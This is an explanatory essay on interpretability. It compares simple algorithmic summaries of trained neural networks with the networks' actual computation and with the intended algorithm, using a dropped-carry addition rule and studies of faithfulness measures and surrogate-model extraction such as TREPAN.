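# Simple algorithmic summaries of neural networks, and how they compare with what the network was meant to compute

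## The network, its summary and the intended algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a training procedure sets using examples. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output, so people who want to know them have to work them out afterwards. In a large network, with billions of constants, they cannot follow every step. Instead, they offer a simpler algorithm, such as "it adds the digits and carries", "it searches for a path" or "it pursues the coin".

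The *actual computation* of a trained network is everything it does between input and output. A *proxy algorithm*, or *summary*, is a simpler algorithm that someone proposes as a description of what the network does. The *intended algorithm* is the rule or procedure that the developers meant the network to learn. A summary can describe the network inaccurately, and the network can differ from the intended algorithm, and either can happen without the other.

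### Weights, activations and training

The smallest model of this kind is a straight line, y = ax + b. As Cold Takes' *Supplement to why AI alignment could be hard* explains, each choice of a and b gives a different candidate model, and fitting the line means picking the candidate with the smallest errors.

A neural network chains many such small functions together. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) trained networks small enough to describe in full. Each has one input node, three middle layers of eight, four and eight nodes, and one output node. Every node after the input multiplies each number from the previous layer by a constant, adds up the results and adds one more constant. Nodes in the three middle layers then replace a negative total with zero. The 101 constants, 80 multipliers and 21 added constants, are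 the *weights*. The numbers that the nodes produce for a particular input are the *activations*. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

Morrison and colleagues trained these networks on values of x between −50 and 50, with 2x + 2 as the target. The *training distribution* is the range of inputs used in training, together with how often each appears. After each batch of examples, the training procedure adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the error. It did not specify what a network should do with inputs outside the training range, or how it should get from x to 2x + 2.

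### Same outputs, different steps

A *function* specifies which output goes with each input, while an *algorithm* also specifies the steps that produce it. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives a table that maps 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10. A network trained on it might double the input and then add two, add one and then double, or memorise the four answers. The first two methods give the same output for every number, so testing outputs can't distinguish them. Testing an input outside the table, such as 5, would reveal memorisation.

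Machines with the same outputs can work very differently inside. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a report on theories of consciousness, reproduces an example in which a network of four binary units and a computer of 117 units produce identical outputs using different algorithms.

On the standard view, as Morrison describes it, the network's own algorithm is 2(x + 1), rather than the equivalent 2x + 2, only if some intermediate part of the network corresponds to x + 1. He finds this view unproductive because researchers have located such parts for only a handful of tasks in a handful of networks. Others have gone further and denied that neural networks implement algorithms at all. So for any given network, there may be no short algorithm that fits.

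### A sum with a missing carry

Column addition, the method children learn at school, starts at the right. In each column the pupil adds the two digits and any carry coming in, writes down the last digit of the total, and carries 1 to the next column if the total reaches 10. With aᵢ and bᵢ for the digits in column i, cᵢ for the incoming carry and no carry into the units column (c₀ = 0):

- digit written: (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10
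- carry onward: cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ ≥ 10, otherwise 0

Now take a simpler rule. It writes digits in the same way, but it ignores the incoming carry when it decides whether to carry onward, so that cᵢ₊₁ = 1 only if aᵢ + bᵢ ≥ 10. Here are both rules on 47 + 58:

| Column | Digits | Column addition | Simpler rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 7 + 8 = 15 | write 5, carry 1 | write 5, carry 1 |
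| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9, plus the carry = 10 | write 0, carry 1 | write 0, carry nothing |
| Hundreds | none | write 1 | write 0 |
| Answer | | 105 | 005 |

The two rules give different results only when a column's digits sum to 9 and a carry comes in (how often that happens is covered in the next section). Both rules give the right answer on 47 + 52 and 68 + 57.

Some real language models do something close to this. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, each with seven or eight billion weights. A language model writes from left to right, so it writes the leading digits of a sum before the later ones, even though a carry from the later columns can change the leading digits. Baeumel and colleagues summarize the models as looking only one column ahead. In 147 + 255 the tens digits sum to 9, so whether a carry reaches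 the hundreds depends on the units, which are two columns ahead. The simpler rule above would give 302. Baeumel and colleagues' rule instead picks carry or no carry at random when the column ahead sums to 9, so it gets the first digit of 402 right half the time.

Other networks trained to add do it differently, so knowing that a network was trained to add is not enough to tell which method it uses. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind current language models, to add five-digit numbers. It had low error on sums such as 45 + 55, where the simpler rule already fails, and high error on sums such as 445 + 555, where a carry has to pass through two columns in a row that each sum to nine. They found that the network computes each middle digit of the answer from that digit's own column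 and the two to its right, so its computation lies between the two rules. The small transformers in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) pass carries through several columns. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that in two-layer networks the first layer mostly adds the digits in each position and the second determines which positions need a carried one.

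### Three comparisons

Suppose the developers meant a network to do column addition, and someone offers a summary of what it learned. One can compare the summary with the network, the network with the intended algorithm, and the summary with the intended algorithm. On the single input 47 + 58, where the intended answer is 105, the comparisons can come apart like this:

| Network's output | Summary's prediction | What has gone wrong |
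| --- | --- | --- |
| 005 | 005 | The network departs from the intention; the summary describes it correctly |
| 005 | 105 | The summary matches the intention and misdescribes the network |
| 105 | 005 | The network is right; the summary misdescribes it |

The worrying case is a network that outputs 005 where its summary predicts 105. Someone who knows what the network is for, and tries only easy sums, will tend to summarize it as doing what it was meant to do. The summary will then match the intended algorithm perfectly, but that match is no evidence that the network does too. Developers mostly want to know how the network itself compares with what they intended, and a comparison made through a summary is only as good as the summary's fit to the network.

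### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing any system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the *computational* level, the register performs addition. At the *algorithmic* level, it represents numbers in some notation, and if the notation is decimal, it adds the least significant digits first and carries. At the *implementation* level, gears or silicon circuits execute those steps. The paper recommends that every study of a network state which level its main claim belongs to.

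Doubling first and adding first differ only at the algorithmic level, while column addition and the simpler rule also differ at the computational level because they give different sums. Marr's "computational level" concerns inputs and outputs, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* warns that taking it to mean the algorithm causes confusion. The actual computation, in the sense given above, includes all three levels.

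Some algorithms are more detailed versions of others. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two textbook forms of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the result is less than the smaller number. The other takes the remainder in a single step, without specifying how. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but a program that finds remainders another way implements only the remainder version. Two summaries of one network can be related in the same way, in which case both are true and one gives more detail.

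### A part exactly, or the whole roughly

*Coarse-graining* means treating many detailed states or outputs as one, which gives a less detailed description that covers more cases. It is one of two ways to make a network's computation small enough to think about. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* (Jenner, 2022) borrows both from mathematics. A *subset* keeps some elements of a set and drops the rest. A *quotient*, which is the coarse-graining approach, sorts all the elements into classes and treats each class as a single thing. A chapter of a book is like a subset because it fixes every word on its own pages but leaves the rest of the book open. A plot summary is like a quotient because it constrains the whole book a little without fixing any sentence.

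An exact account of one part and a rough account of the whole tend to support different predictions. If the network computes a function f, the exact account typically gives f(x), but only for some inputs x. The rough account gives q(f(x)) for all inputs, where q groups outputs together. For a network that adds, "when no column reaches 10, it writes the sum of each column" is an exact description on a subset of inputs. "Its answer is odd exactly when one of the two numbers is odd and the other even" is a quotient description. The quotient covers every sum, but it cannot reveal the missing carry because it is true of both column addition and the simpler rule. For example, 105 and 005 are both odd.

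Jenner counts most work in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) as subset work. His typical example is the analysis of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes one type of sentence with the right name. His example of a quotient is the familiar account of image classifiers in which early layers detect curves, later layers combine them into more complicated features, and the last layers produce a label. The two approaches coincide when the subset covers the whole, as he thinks happened when researchers worked out nearly everything in a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock). A quotient in his sense is a rough account of the algorithm the network uses, so a simple function fitted only to the network's outputs does not qualify.

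One reader of the essay saw the pairing the other way round, and pointed out that a broad high-level model works only within some domain of validity, so it too is limited to a subset of inputs. The objection seems right, so a summary needs a stated *scope*, the set or distribution of inputs for which its author claims it holds.

### Simplify then step, or step then simplify

A rough description of the whole is easy to produce and hard to hold to account. Jenner (2023), in *Research agenda: Formalizing abstractions of computations*, proposes a condition for it. Treat the computation as a series of states, with a rule f that takes each state to the next. A simplification α maps each full state to a smaller one. For α to respect the structure of the computation, there must be a simple step g that works on the small states alone and keeps pace with the full computation:

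```
full state m     --- full step f --->     f(m)
     |                                      |
 simplify (α)                          simplify (α)
     v                                      v
small state α(m) --- simple step g --->  α(f(m))
```

Both routes from the top left of the diagram to the bottom right must give the same result, so that g(α(m)) = α(f(m)) for every state m. Mathematicians say that such a diagram *commutes*. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) applies the same kind of condition to physical systems that serve as computers. It allows one system to have several valid descriptions at once, from a detailed physical readout through a coarser symbolic state to a still coarser account of the task.

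Suppose a machine actually does column addition, and its state holds the two numbers, its position, the current carry and the digits written so far. Suppose also that α drops the digits of the finished columns. This loses no information needed for the rest of the sum, because the finished columns can affect it only through the carry. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes this kind of simplification for dynamical systems, in which two histories are merged when they are equivalent for predicting what comes next. In column addition, every history falls into one of two classes, carry or no carry.

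With the same α but the simpler rule as g, the two routes disagree. After the units column of 47 + 58, the small state has a carry of 1 and a written 5. Taking the full step and then simplifying gives a carry of 1 and the digits 05, while simplifying and then applying the simpler rule gives a carry of 0 and the digits 05. The fault lies in g, because the routes would have agreed if g were the column-addition step.

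Suppose instead that α drops the carry as well. Then no deterministic g gives the right next digit for every sum. After the units column, 47 + 58 and 41 + 54 have the same small state, with a 5 written and the digits 4 and 5 still to add, but the next digit is 0 in the first sum and 9 in the second. g can only assign a probability to each digit. Six pairs of units digits sum to 5 and four sum to 15, so if all digits are equally likely, g should write 9 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. These probabilities depend on the distribution of inputs. If no number ends in a digit above 4, the units column never produces a carry, and g can write 9 every time.

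Jenner calls such an abstraction *leaky*. He expects nearly every usable abstraction of a neural network to be leaky, because interpretations leave out at least the exact values of the weights, which have some effect on the output. He therefore thinks a full theory will need a probability distribution over inputs and a simple step that returns probabilities. The random choice in Baeumel and colleagues' rule is such a step, needed because the small state lacks the column that would determine the right choice.

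People disagree about how much this matters. A commenter on the agenda argued that leaks are the main subject, and estimated only a 20% chance that a safety result would be useful if it required the diagram to commute. Jenner agreed that practical abstractions leak, but he thought the exact case was a reasonable place to start as long as its lessons carry over to leaky abstractions, though he had no theorem or experiment to show that they do.

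The diagram also matches steps one to one, which is awkward for networks. Column addition takes one step per column, while Quirke and Barez's transformer has a single layer and works out each digit of the answer in one pass. Jenner lists this as a limitation of the framework and suggests that an abstraction should also specify which moments in the full computation count as steps.

A diagram can commute perfectly and still be useless. If α keeps everything, g is just f and the "summary" is the whole network again. α can also discard everything, leaving one small state that g maps to itself, so the routes always agree. Jenner excludes both cases by also requiring that the abstraction be as small as possible and help predict some aspect of the output that people care about. A subtler case is harder to exclude with these requirements: α sends every state to the final answer that the computation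 will reach, and g does nothing. The diagram then commutes for any computation, but the "abstraction" contains no steps. Jenner hopes that the right version of his two requirements will favour descriptions that reflect the computation's inner structure, but he concedes that further criteria may be necessary.

A proxy algorithm has to be short because it is meant for people to use. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* drops this requirement. The center expects networks in general to be too complex for people to understand fully, so it has in mind explanations in a formal language, possibly as large as the network itself, for another algorithm to read.

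### What "intended" can mean

Developers who say they meant a network to add may mean that it should give the right outputs on the training inputs, give the right outputs on all inputs, or reach the right outputs by a particular procedure.

A training set might happen to contain no sum in which a carry enters a column whose digits total 9. A network that follows the simpler rule would then get every training example right, so it does what its developers intended if only training inputs count. If all inputs count, the rule is a shortcut (discussed in a later section), because it gives the wrong answer for 47 + 58. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the general danger that a model can do well on its training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and still act unsafely in another setting. This could happen if the inputs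 shift, for instance, or if an adversary searches for the worst one.

Requiring a network to follow a particular procedure is stricter still. Quirke and Barez note that their transformer cannot add as people do, starting from the units, because it has to produce the highest digit first. A network that took enough of the lower digits into account to get every sum right would still not be using the schoolbook method, though for addition hardly anyone would mind.

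People start to care how a network gets its answers when they cannot check those answers. Five-digit addition has 10 billion possible questions, and Quirke and Barez trained on 1.8 million of them. In most tasks worth automating, there is no easy way to get the correct answers for the remaining inputs. Knowing the network's procedure then gives people a reason to expect right answers on inputs that nobody has tried. Jenner hypothesizes that, for complicated computations, the most practical way to guarantee that a short program's outputs will be similar to the network's over many inputs is to copy the network's internal structure. He grants that a program with such a guarantee would be very useful even if it worked in a completely different way. He says he has little support for the hypothesis except that it seems plausible and holds in some examples.

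A developer who requires a particular procedure must also specify in how much detail the network must follow it. For example, a network that finds remainders by repeated subtraction complies if the developer intended Euclid's method with remainders. But if the developer intended repeated subtraction, a network that finds remainders another way does not comply, even if it always gives the correct greatest common divisor.

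## What it means for a summary to be incorrect

A summary can leave out most of what a network does and still be true. Suppose that, given 46 + 58, one network outputs 104 and another outputs 004. The summary "the answer is even" is true of both networks, while the more specific summary "the answer is 104" is false of the second.

A summary can be incorrect in four ways:

- It gives outputs that differ from the network's on inputs within its scope.
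- It gives the network's outputs, but by steps that the network does not take.
- Its author claims too wide a scope, so it fails on some of the inputs it is supposed to cover.
- It is true as far as it goes, but its *remainder*, the part of the network's computation that it leaves out, matters for the purpose.

These kinds of error overlap. A summary that claims too wide a scope also gives wrong outputs, but its author can fix this by narrowing the claim and keeping the algorithm. Leaving out an important part of what the network does doesn't make any statement in the summary false, so it is an error only if the summary is meant for a job that needs that part.

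### Reproducing the network's mistakes

A summary describes the network, so it has to give the network's answers, including the wrong ones. Its *fidelity* is the share of inputs in scope on which its output matches the network's. The summary "it adds correctly" matches the network exactly when the network is right, so its fidelity equals the network's accuracy. If the network is right 99% of the time, the summary has 99% fidelity, but it is still false and predicts none of the network's mistakes.

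Quirke and Barez's one-layer transformer is a network of this kind. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* puts its accuracy at 99% and gives its answer to 555 + 446 as 0901, where the correct answer is 1001. The simpler rule from the previous section, which ignores the incoming carry when it decides whether to carry onward, also gives 0901. But that rule gives 000 for 45 + 55, and Quirke and Barez found low error on such sums. They wrote out their own summary of the network as pseudocode, and working through it by hand gives a third answer to 555 + 446:

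| Sum | Correct answer | Simpler rule | Published pseudocode | Reported for the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 + 55 | 100 | 000 | 100 | low error |
| 555 + 446 | 1001 | 0901 | 0001 | 0901 |

If the reported 0901 is right, neither algorithm describes the network on both sums. Like the network, the pseudocode fails when a carry has to pass through two columns that each total 9, but it gives different digits from the network's. A coarser summary, that the network gets such sums wrong, may well be true.

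The summary "it adds correctly" is very nearly true of some later networks. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* describes 46 small networks trained on data with extra sums of the difficult kind, 29 of which failed on fewer than 10 of a million test questions.

### How often the simpler rule is wrong

Suppose a network does column addition perfectly and someone summarizes it with the simpler rule. The two differ when a column's digits total 9 and a carry comes in. If every digit is uniformly random, a column has 100 equally likely pairs of digits. Ten of them total 9 (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on), a probability of 0.10. Nine pairs total 10, eight total 11, and so on down to one that totals 18, so 45 pairs produce a carry on their own, a probability of 0.45.

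In a two-digit sum, only the tens column can receive a carry, so the rule is wrong only when the units digits produce a carry and the tens digits total 9. This happens with probability 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045, or 4.5%. In a three-digit sum, the rule also fails when the tens digits produce a carry and the hundreds digits total 9, which is equally likely. The two failures can't both happen, because the tens digits can't total both 9 and at least 10, so their probabilities add up to 0.09, or 9%. This already includes sums where a carry from the units should pass through both the tens and the hundreds, because the rule fails at the tens in those sums.

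For longer sums, let r(n) be the probability that the rule and true addition agree on n digits. They agree on n digits if they agree on the lowest n − 1, except where column n − 1 produces a carry and the top column totals 9. A column that produces a carry from its own digits cannot itself be where the rule fails, so the exception has probability 0.045 × r(n − 2). This gives

r(n) = r(n − 1) − 0.045 × r(n − 2), with r(0) = r(1) = 1.

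| Digits in each number | Sums on which the rule is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 9.0% |
| 5 | 17.4% |
| 10 | 35.1% |

These rates are enough to reject the simpler rule as a summary of the one-layer transformer. A network that followed the rule would get about 83% of random five-digit sums right, well below the reported 99%. A network that failed only when a carry had to pass through two successive columns that each total 9 would get 3 × 0.45 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1.35% of the sums wrong, which fits the reported accuracy much better.

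All of these figures assume uniformly random digits. The simpler rule is never wrong on data with no carry into a column that totals 9, and always wrong on data where every sum has such a carry, as 47 + 58 does. The rule and the network are the same in both cases, so an error rate can't be interpreted without knowing which inputs it covers.

### A scope claimed too wide

Addition networks also show how a summary that works on familiar inputs can fail on others. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports what happened when researchers gave such networks 20-digit sums, longer than those in training. Almost all the failures were on sums with at least three carries, at least two of them consecutive. "It adds 20-digit numbers" would have looked right to anyone who tried only sums with few carries. (Simplified models that fit known inputs and fail on new ones are the subject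 of the next section.)

The scope of a summary is harder to tell for language tasks. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. For each sentence template, they searched separately for the *circuit*, the set of connections inside the network that matter most for the task. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group shared almost no connections with those from the other. A summary based on one group would therefore describe steps the network does not take on the other, even though a person would consider both groups the same task.

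In one case, the full network gave plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular verbs after "The teachers the parent". Wu and colleagues then let only the circuit found for a different sentence, "The senators like to watch television shows and", respond to the input. This time the network gave singular verbs 0.22 more probability than plural verbs.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which comes from a few narrow tasks and models that are very small by current standards. Still, anyone who tests a summary on one phrasing and claims that it describes the whole task needs to show that it holds for other phrasings.

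### Measuring the disagreement

The *disagreement rate* is one minus the fidelity. It's easy to understand, but it counts every difference equally, so answering 104 instead of 105 counts as much as answering 005. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, the networks' wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, but these were concentrated in the first two positions, where errors change the number most.

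The disagreement rate also does not account for how confident the network is. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a *divergence* measures how much the summary's probabilities differ from these. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all outputs y of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), where p is the network's probability and q is the summary's. Suppose the output is one of two digits. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the summary gives 0.49 and 0.51, the top answers differ but the divergence is only 0.0008 (with natural logarithms). If the network gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the summary gives 0.51 and 0.49, the top answers agree but the divergence is 0.62. This measure suits summaries that return probabilities. A summary that returns one definite answer gives every other answer a probability of 0, so the divergence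 is infinite if the network gives any of those other answers a nonzero probability.

Another option is to compare average losses, which shows whether the summary performs the task about as well as the network does. This can go badly wrong. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0:

| Sum | Correct answer | Network | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47 + 52 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 41 + 54 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
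| 47 + 58 | 105 | 005 | 105 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 125 | 115 |

The network and the summary both have an average loss of 0.25, so the difference is zero. Yet they disagree on half the sums, and the summary doesn't predict the network's one mistake. Similar loss therefore doesn't imply agreement, but close agreement does imply similar accuracy. If two predictors disagree on 1% of inputs, their accuracies can't differ by more than one percentage point.

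Scores that divide by the size of an effect have a further problem. Wu and colleagues measure how much the full network's preference between verbs changes when the noun changes (Q), and how much it changes when only the circuit responds (Q′). They define *unfaithfulness* as |1 − Q′/Q|, which becomes enormous when Q is close to zero. For one sentence, it was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and rose to around 80 with a larger one. Some invented numbers show why:

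| Sentence | Q | Q′ | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

The gap is the same size in both rows. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up Q and Q′ over all sentences before dividing, so that sentences with a tiny Q count for less. But opposite errors cancel in these totals, as they do in average loss. In this example both totals are 0.81, so the pooled score is a perfect 0. Also reporting the average size of the gap would guard against this.

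The *worst case* is the largest disagreement on any input in scope, however rarely that input occurs. For the simpler rule on two-digit sums, the worst case is an answer that is off by 100, whether such sums make up 4.5% of the data or one in a million. Random testing easily misses a rare worst case, so establishing one takes a deliberate search or a proof (a later section covers guarantees).

Whichever measure people use, a network that answers at random sometimes gives different answers to the same input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of the explanations language models give for their own answers, attributes some, but not most, of the apparent errors in those explanations to this randomness.

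### The same outputs by different steps

None of these measures depends on how the network reaches its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful* over a data distribution to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's. By these definitions, "double, then add two" can be behaviourally faithful to a network that adds one and then doubles, but it is not explanatorily faithful.

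The definition assumes that a network contains one true account of how it works, which an explanation can match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, and a later section discusses whether several algorithms can fit equally well. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar definition but adds that an explanation's quality also depends on the goals and abilities of the person using it.

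Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction using Marr's levels. *Computational unfaithfulness* is a difference between the input-output functions of the circuit and the full network, while *algorithmic unfaithfulness* is a difference between the procedures they follow. Low computational unfaithfulness is necessary for low algorithmic unfaithfulness, but they regard it as only a crude substitute. They use it because there is no agreed and practical way to measure algorithmic unfaithfulness. They also point out that a circuit can match the network on one input by coincidence. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) similarly warns that a large AI model used to study people may behave as they do while using different representations or search strategies.

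*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that when scientists train a network to predict a natural phenomenon, even a perfect description of a network with perfect predictions does not establish how the phenomenon works. Two phenomena with different internal structures could produce the same data, and so the same network and the same description.

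### Requiring each step to match

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn the demand for matching steps into conditions that people can test. They divide the network into consecutive components and the summary into the same number of steps. A function α translates the network's activations into the summary's terms, and a function γ translates back. For inputs drawn from a stated distribution, each of these must hold with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted error:

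1. *Prefix equivalence*: after any number of steps, the summary's state equals the network's translated state.
2. *Component equivalence*: if one step of the summary starts from the network's own translated state, it produces the network's next translated state.
3. *Prefix replaceability*: if the summary's first steps replace the network's first components, the network's final output stays the same.
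4. *Component replaceability*: the same holds when one step replaces one component.

Component equivalence is the commuting diagram from the previous section with some error allowed. It is not enough by itself, because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole computation can be wrong on up to 50%. With twenty steps the bound reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. For example, when the network does true column addition, the simpler rule gets the outgoing carry wrong in at most 5% of columns if given the correct incoming carry, but over ten columns it gets 35.1% of sums wrong.

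Palumbo and colleagues tested the conditions on a small transformer trained on a logic problem. Each input is a formula made of ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₃", with up to five variables that can each be true or false. The network decides whether some assignment of values makes every clause true, and it was right on 99.76% of test formulas. In their summary, the first layer reads the formula as a list of clauses, and 34 units in the second layer test different assignments. If any of these units is strongly active, the network classifies the formula as satisfiable.

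They compared two descriptions of the 34 units. In the simpler one, a unit switches on if any of a certain set of assignments satisfies the formula. The more complicated one uses decision trees, which allow some assignments to make a unit less active. The errors below are upper 95% confidence limits:

| What they checked | Simpler description | Decision trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State of the 34 units | 30.9% | 18.2% |
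| Network's final answer after substitution | 0.29% | 1.28% |

Someone who checked only the final answer would prefer the simpler description, even though it is much worse at predicting what the units do.

The results also depend on which states the analyst treats as equal. For the first layer, the error was close to zero if "x₀ or x₁" counted as the same clause as "x₁ or x₀", and 84.9% if the order mattered. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing summary of a network that does modular addition. One inner step matched perfectly when they treated states with the same later effects as equal, but failed on every input when they rounded the values to one decimal place instead. Ignoring differences with no later effect seems reasonable, but they acknowledge that it weakens the check on the network's internals. Anyone reporting an error rate for an inner step therefore needs to specify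 what counts as a match, as well as the scope.

### A remainder that matters

The same experiment shows that a summary can contain no errors and still leave out something important. The first-layer summary identified the clauses perfectly on the test formulas, but when Palumbo and colleagues replaced the first layer with it, the network's final answer changed on up to 4.2% of formulas. The list of clauses omits, among other things, the slight influence that earlier clauses have on how the network represents a later one. This omission matters to someone who plans to replace the layer with a program that reads clauses, though hardly at all to someone who wants to know the general method.

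The second layer's summary treats a unit as on if its activation is above 0.5 and off otherwise. When the researchers put the summary's values back into the network, they had to set the "on" units to 2 to get a reliable match. Without this boost, the final answer changed on up to 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simpler description. The summary leaves out how strongly a unit is on, and the network's answer depended on it.

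### How much error is acceptable

The acceptable error depends on what someone will do with the summary. A summary with the same average loss as the network is enough to estimate how many sums the network will get wrong next month, as long as the mix of sums stays the same. Deciding which answers a person should check requires a summary that picks out the network's mistakes. "It adds correctly" is useless for this even at 99% fidelity, while "it fails when a carry passes through two columns totalling 9" could be very useful. If one wrong payment would be a disaster, the worst case matters. People who want to edit the network also need the summary to describe its steps correctly.

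A misleading summary can also be worse than none. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* evaluates a model's explanation of its own answer by whether it helps observer models predict the explained model's answers to related questions. About 15% of the explanations from two small models led every observer to the wrong prediction, compared with about 7% for leading models.

The choice of measure also depends on how the summary will be used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, where each explanation lists the features behind a single decision. One of these measures, *sufficiency*, is the drop in the model's score when only the listed features remain, so a small drop is good. Another, *comprehensiveness*, is the drop when the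 listed features are removed, so a large drop is good.

Suppose a model scores a loan application 0.9 for refusal because of a short credit history, missed payments and high debt. With invented scores for the other combinations, the two measures favour different reasons:

| Reason given | Score with only this reason | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
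| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short history | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Missed payments | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

This choice matters legally in the United States, where a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons. They found that the purpose and legal form of the notice justify some of the procedure's choices but do not settle others. They argue that whoever picks a measure must justify it for the setting. For an applicant who wants to know what to fix, the drop in the score when a reason is removed seems the more relevant figure, which would favour telling them about the missed payments.

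## Fitting a simpler algorithm to inputs and outputs

People who want to summarize a network often can't see its weights. A company may run the model on its own servers, for example, and let outsiders only send inputs and read outputs. The outsiders can still look for a simple algorithm that gives the same outputs, which researchers call a *surrogate model*. The usual procedure is:

1. Fix the scope, for example all pairs of two-digit numbers.
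2. Choose a class of simple algorithms to search, such as decision trees, finite automata or short programs.
3. Choose which inputs to send to the network.
4. Fit an algorithm from the class to the network's outputs.
5. Measure fidelity on fresh inputs from the scope.
6. Search for inputs on which the algorithm and the network disagree, and use them to improve the fit.

A summary has to reproduce the network's mistakes, so it has to be fitted to the network's outputs rather than the correct answers. This makes only a small difference in the code. *ReasonX* (2026) gives a seven-line example in which a network learns from the true labels and then labels the same inputs itself. A decision tree at most three levels deep then learns from the network's labels.

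The class of algorithms also affects what the search can find. A formula that multiplies each digit by a constant and adds the results can express correct addition exactly, but not addition that drops carries. Someone who tries only such formulas will find something close to correct addition, even if the network drops carries.

The search for disagreements works best when it concentrates on inputs where the summary is likely to be wrong. For example, the simpler rule from the earlier sections is wrong on 45% of two-digit sums whose tens digits total 9, ten times its error rate over all two-digit sums. Inputs found this way don't show how often the summary is wrong overall, so fidelity has to be measured on a new random sample after each refit.

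### Decision trees from a network's answers

A *decision tree* puts an input through a series of tests that lead to a leaf, which gives the output. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that builds such a tree from a network's outputs.

TREPAN has the network label all the training examples and starts with a tree that is a single leaf. It then repeatedly replaces the leaf with the highest score with a question. A leaf's score is the share of inputs that reach it multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. Suppose 40% of inputs reach leaf A, where the tree agrees with the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach leaf B, where it agrees 60% of the time. The scores are 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 and 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, so TREPAN splits B first.

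Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data as the tree grows, because every question divides the examples among more leaves. TREPAN avoids this by making new examples. It draws random values for each feature, based on how common they are in the training data, makes sure each example fits the answers that lead to the leaf, and has the network label the results. Craven and Shavlik set it to use at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. A question can have the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", which TREPAN builds by starting with the best single condition and adding others. It stops splitting a leaf when the network gives nearly all inputs there the same label, and stops growing the tree at 15 questions.

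Craven and Shavlik tested it on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that fits trees to the true labels:

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
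| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees TREPAN fitted to the networks were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, which made TREPAN attractive to people who mainly wanted a readable predictor. The trees were less impressive as descriptions of the networks. On the promoter task, the tree agreed with the correct answers more often than with the network's outputs.

Another weakness of TREPAN is the way it invents examples. It draws each feature separately, so it can produce combinations that no real patient has, and then choose questions partly to fit the network's answers to them. This problem doesn't affect the fidelity figures, because Craven and Shavlik measured them on held-out real examples.

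### Extracting a finite automaton

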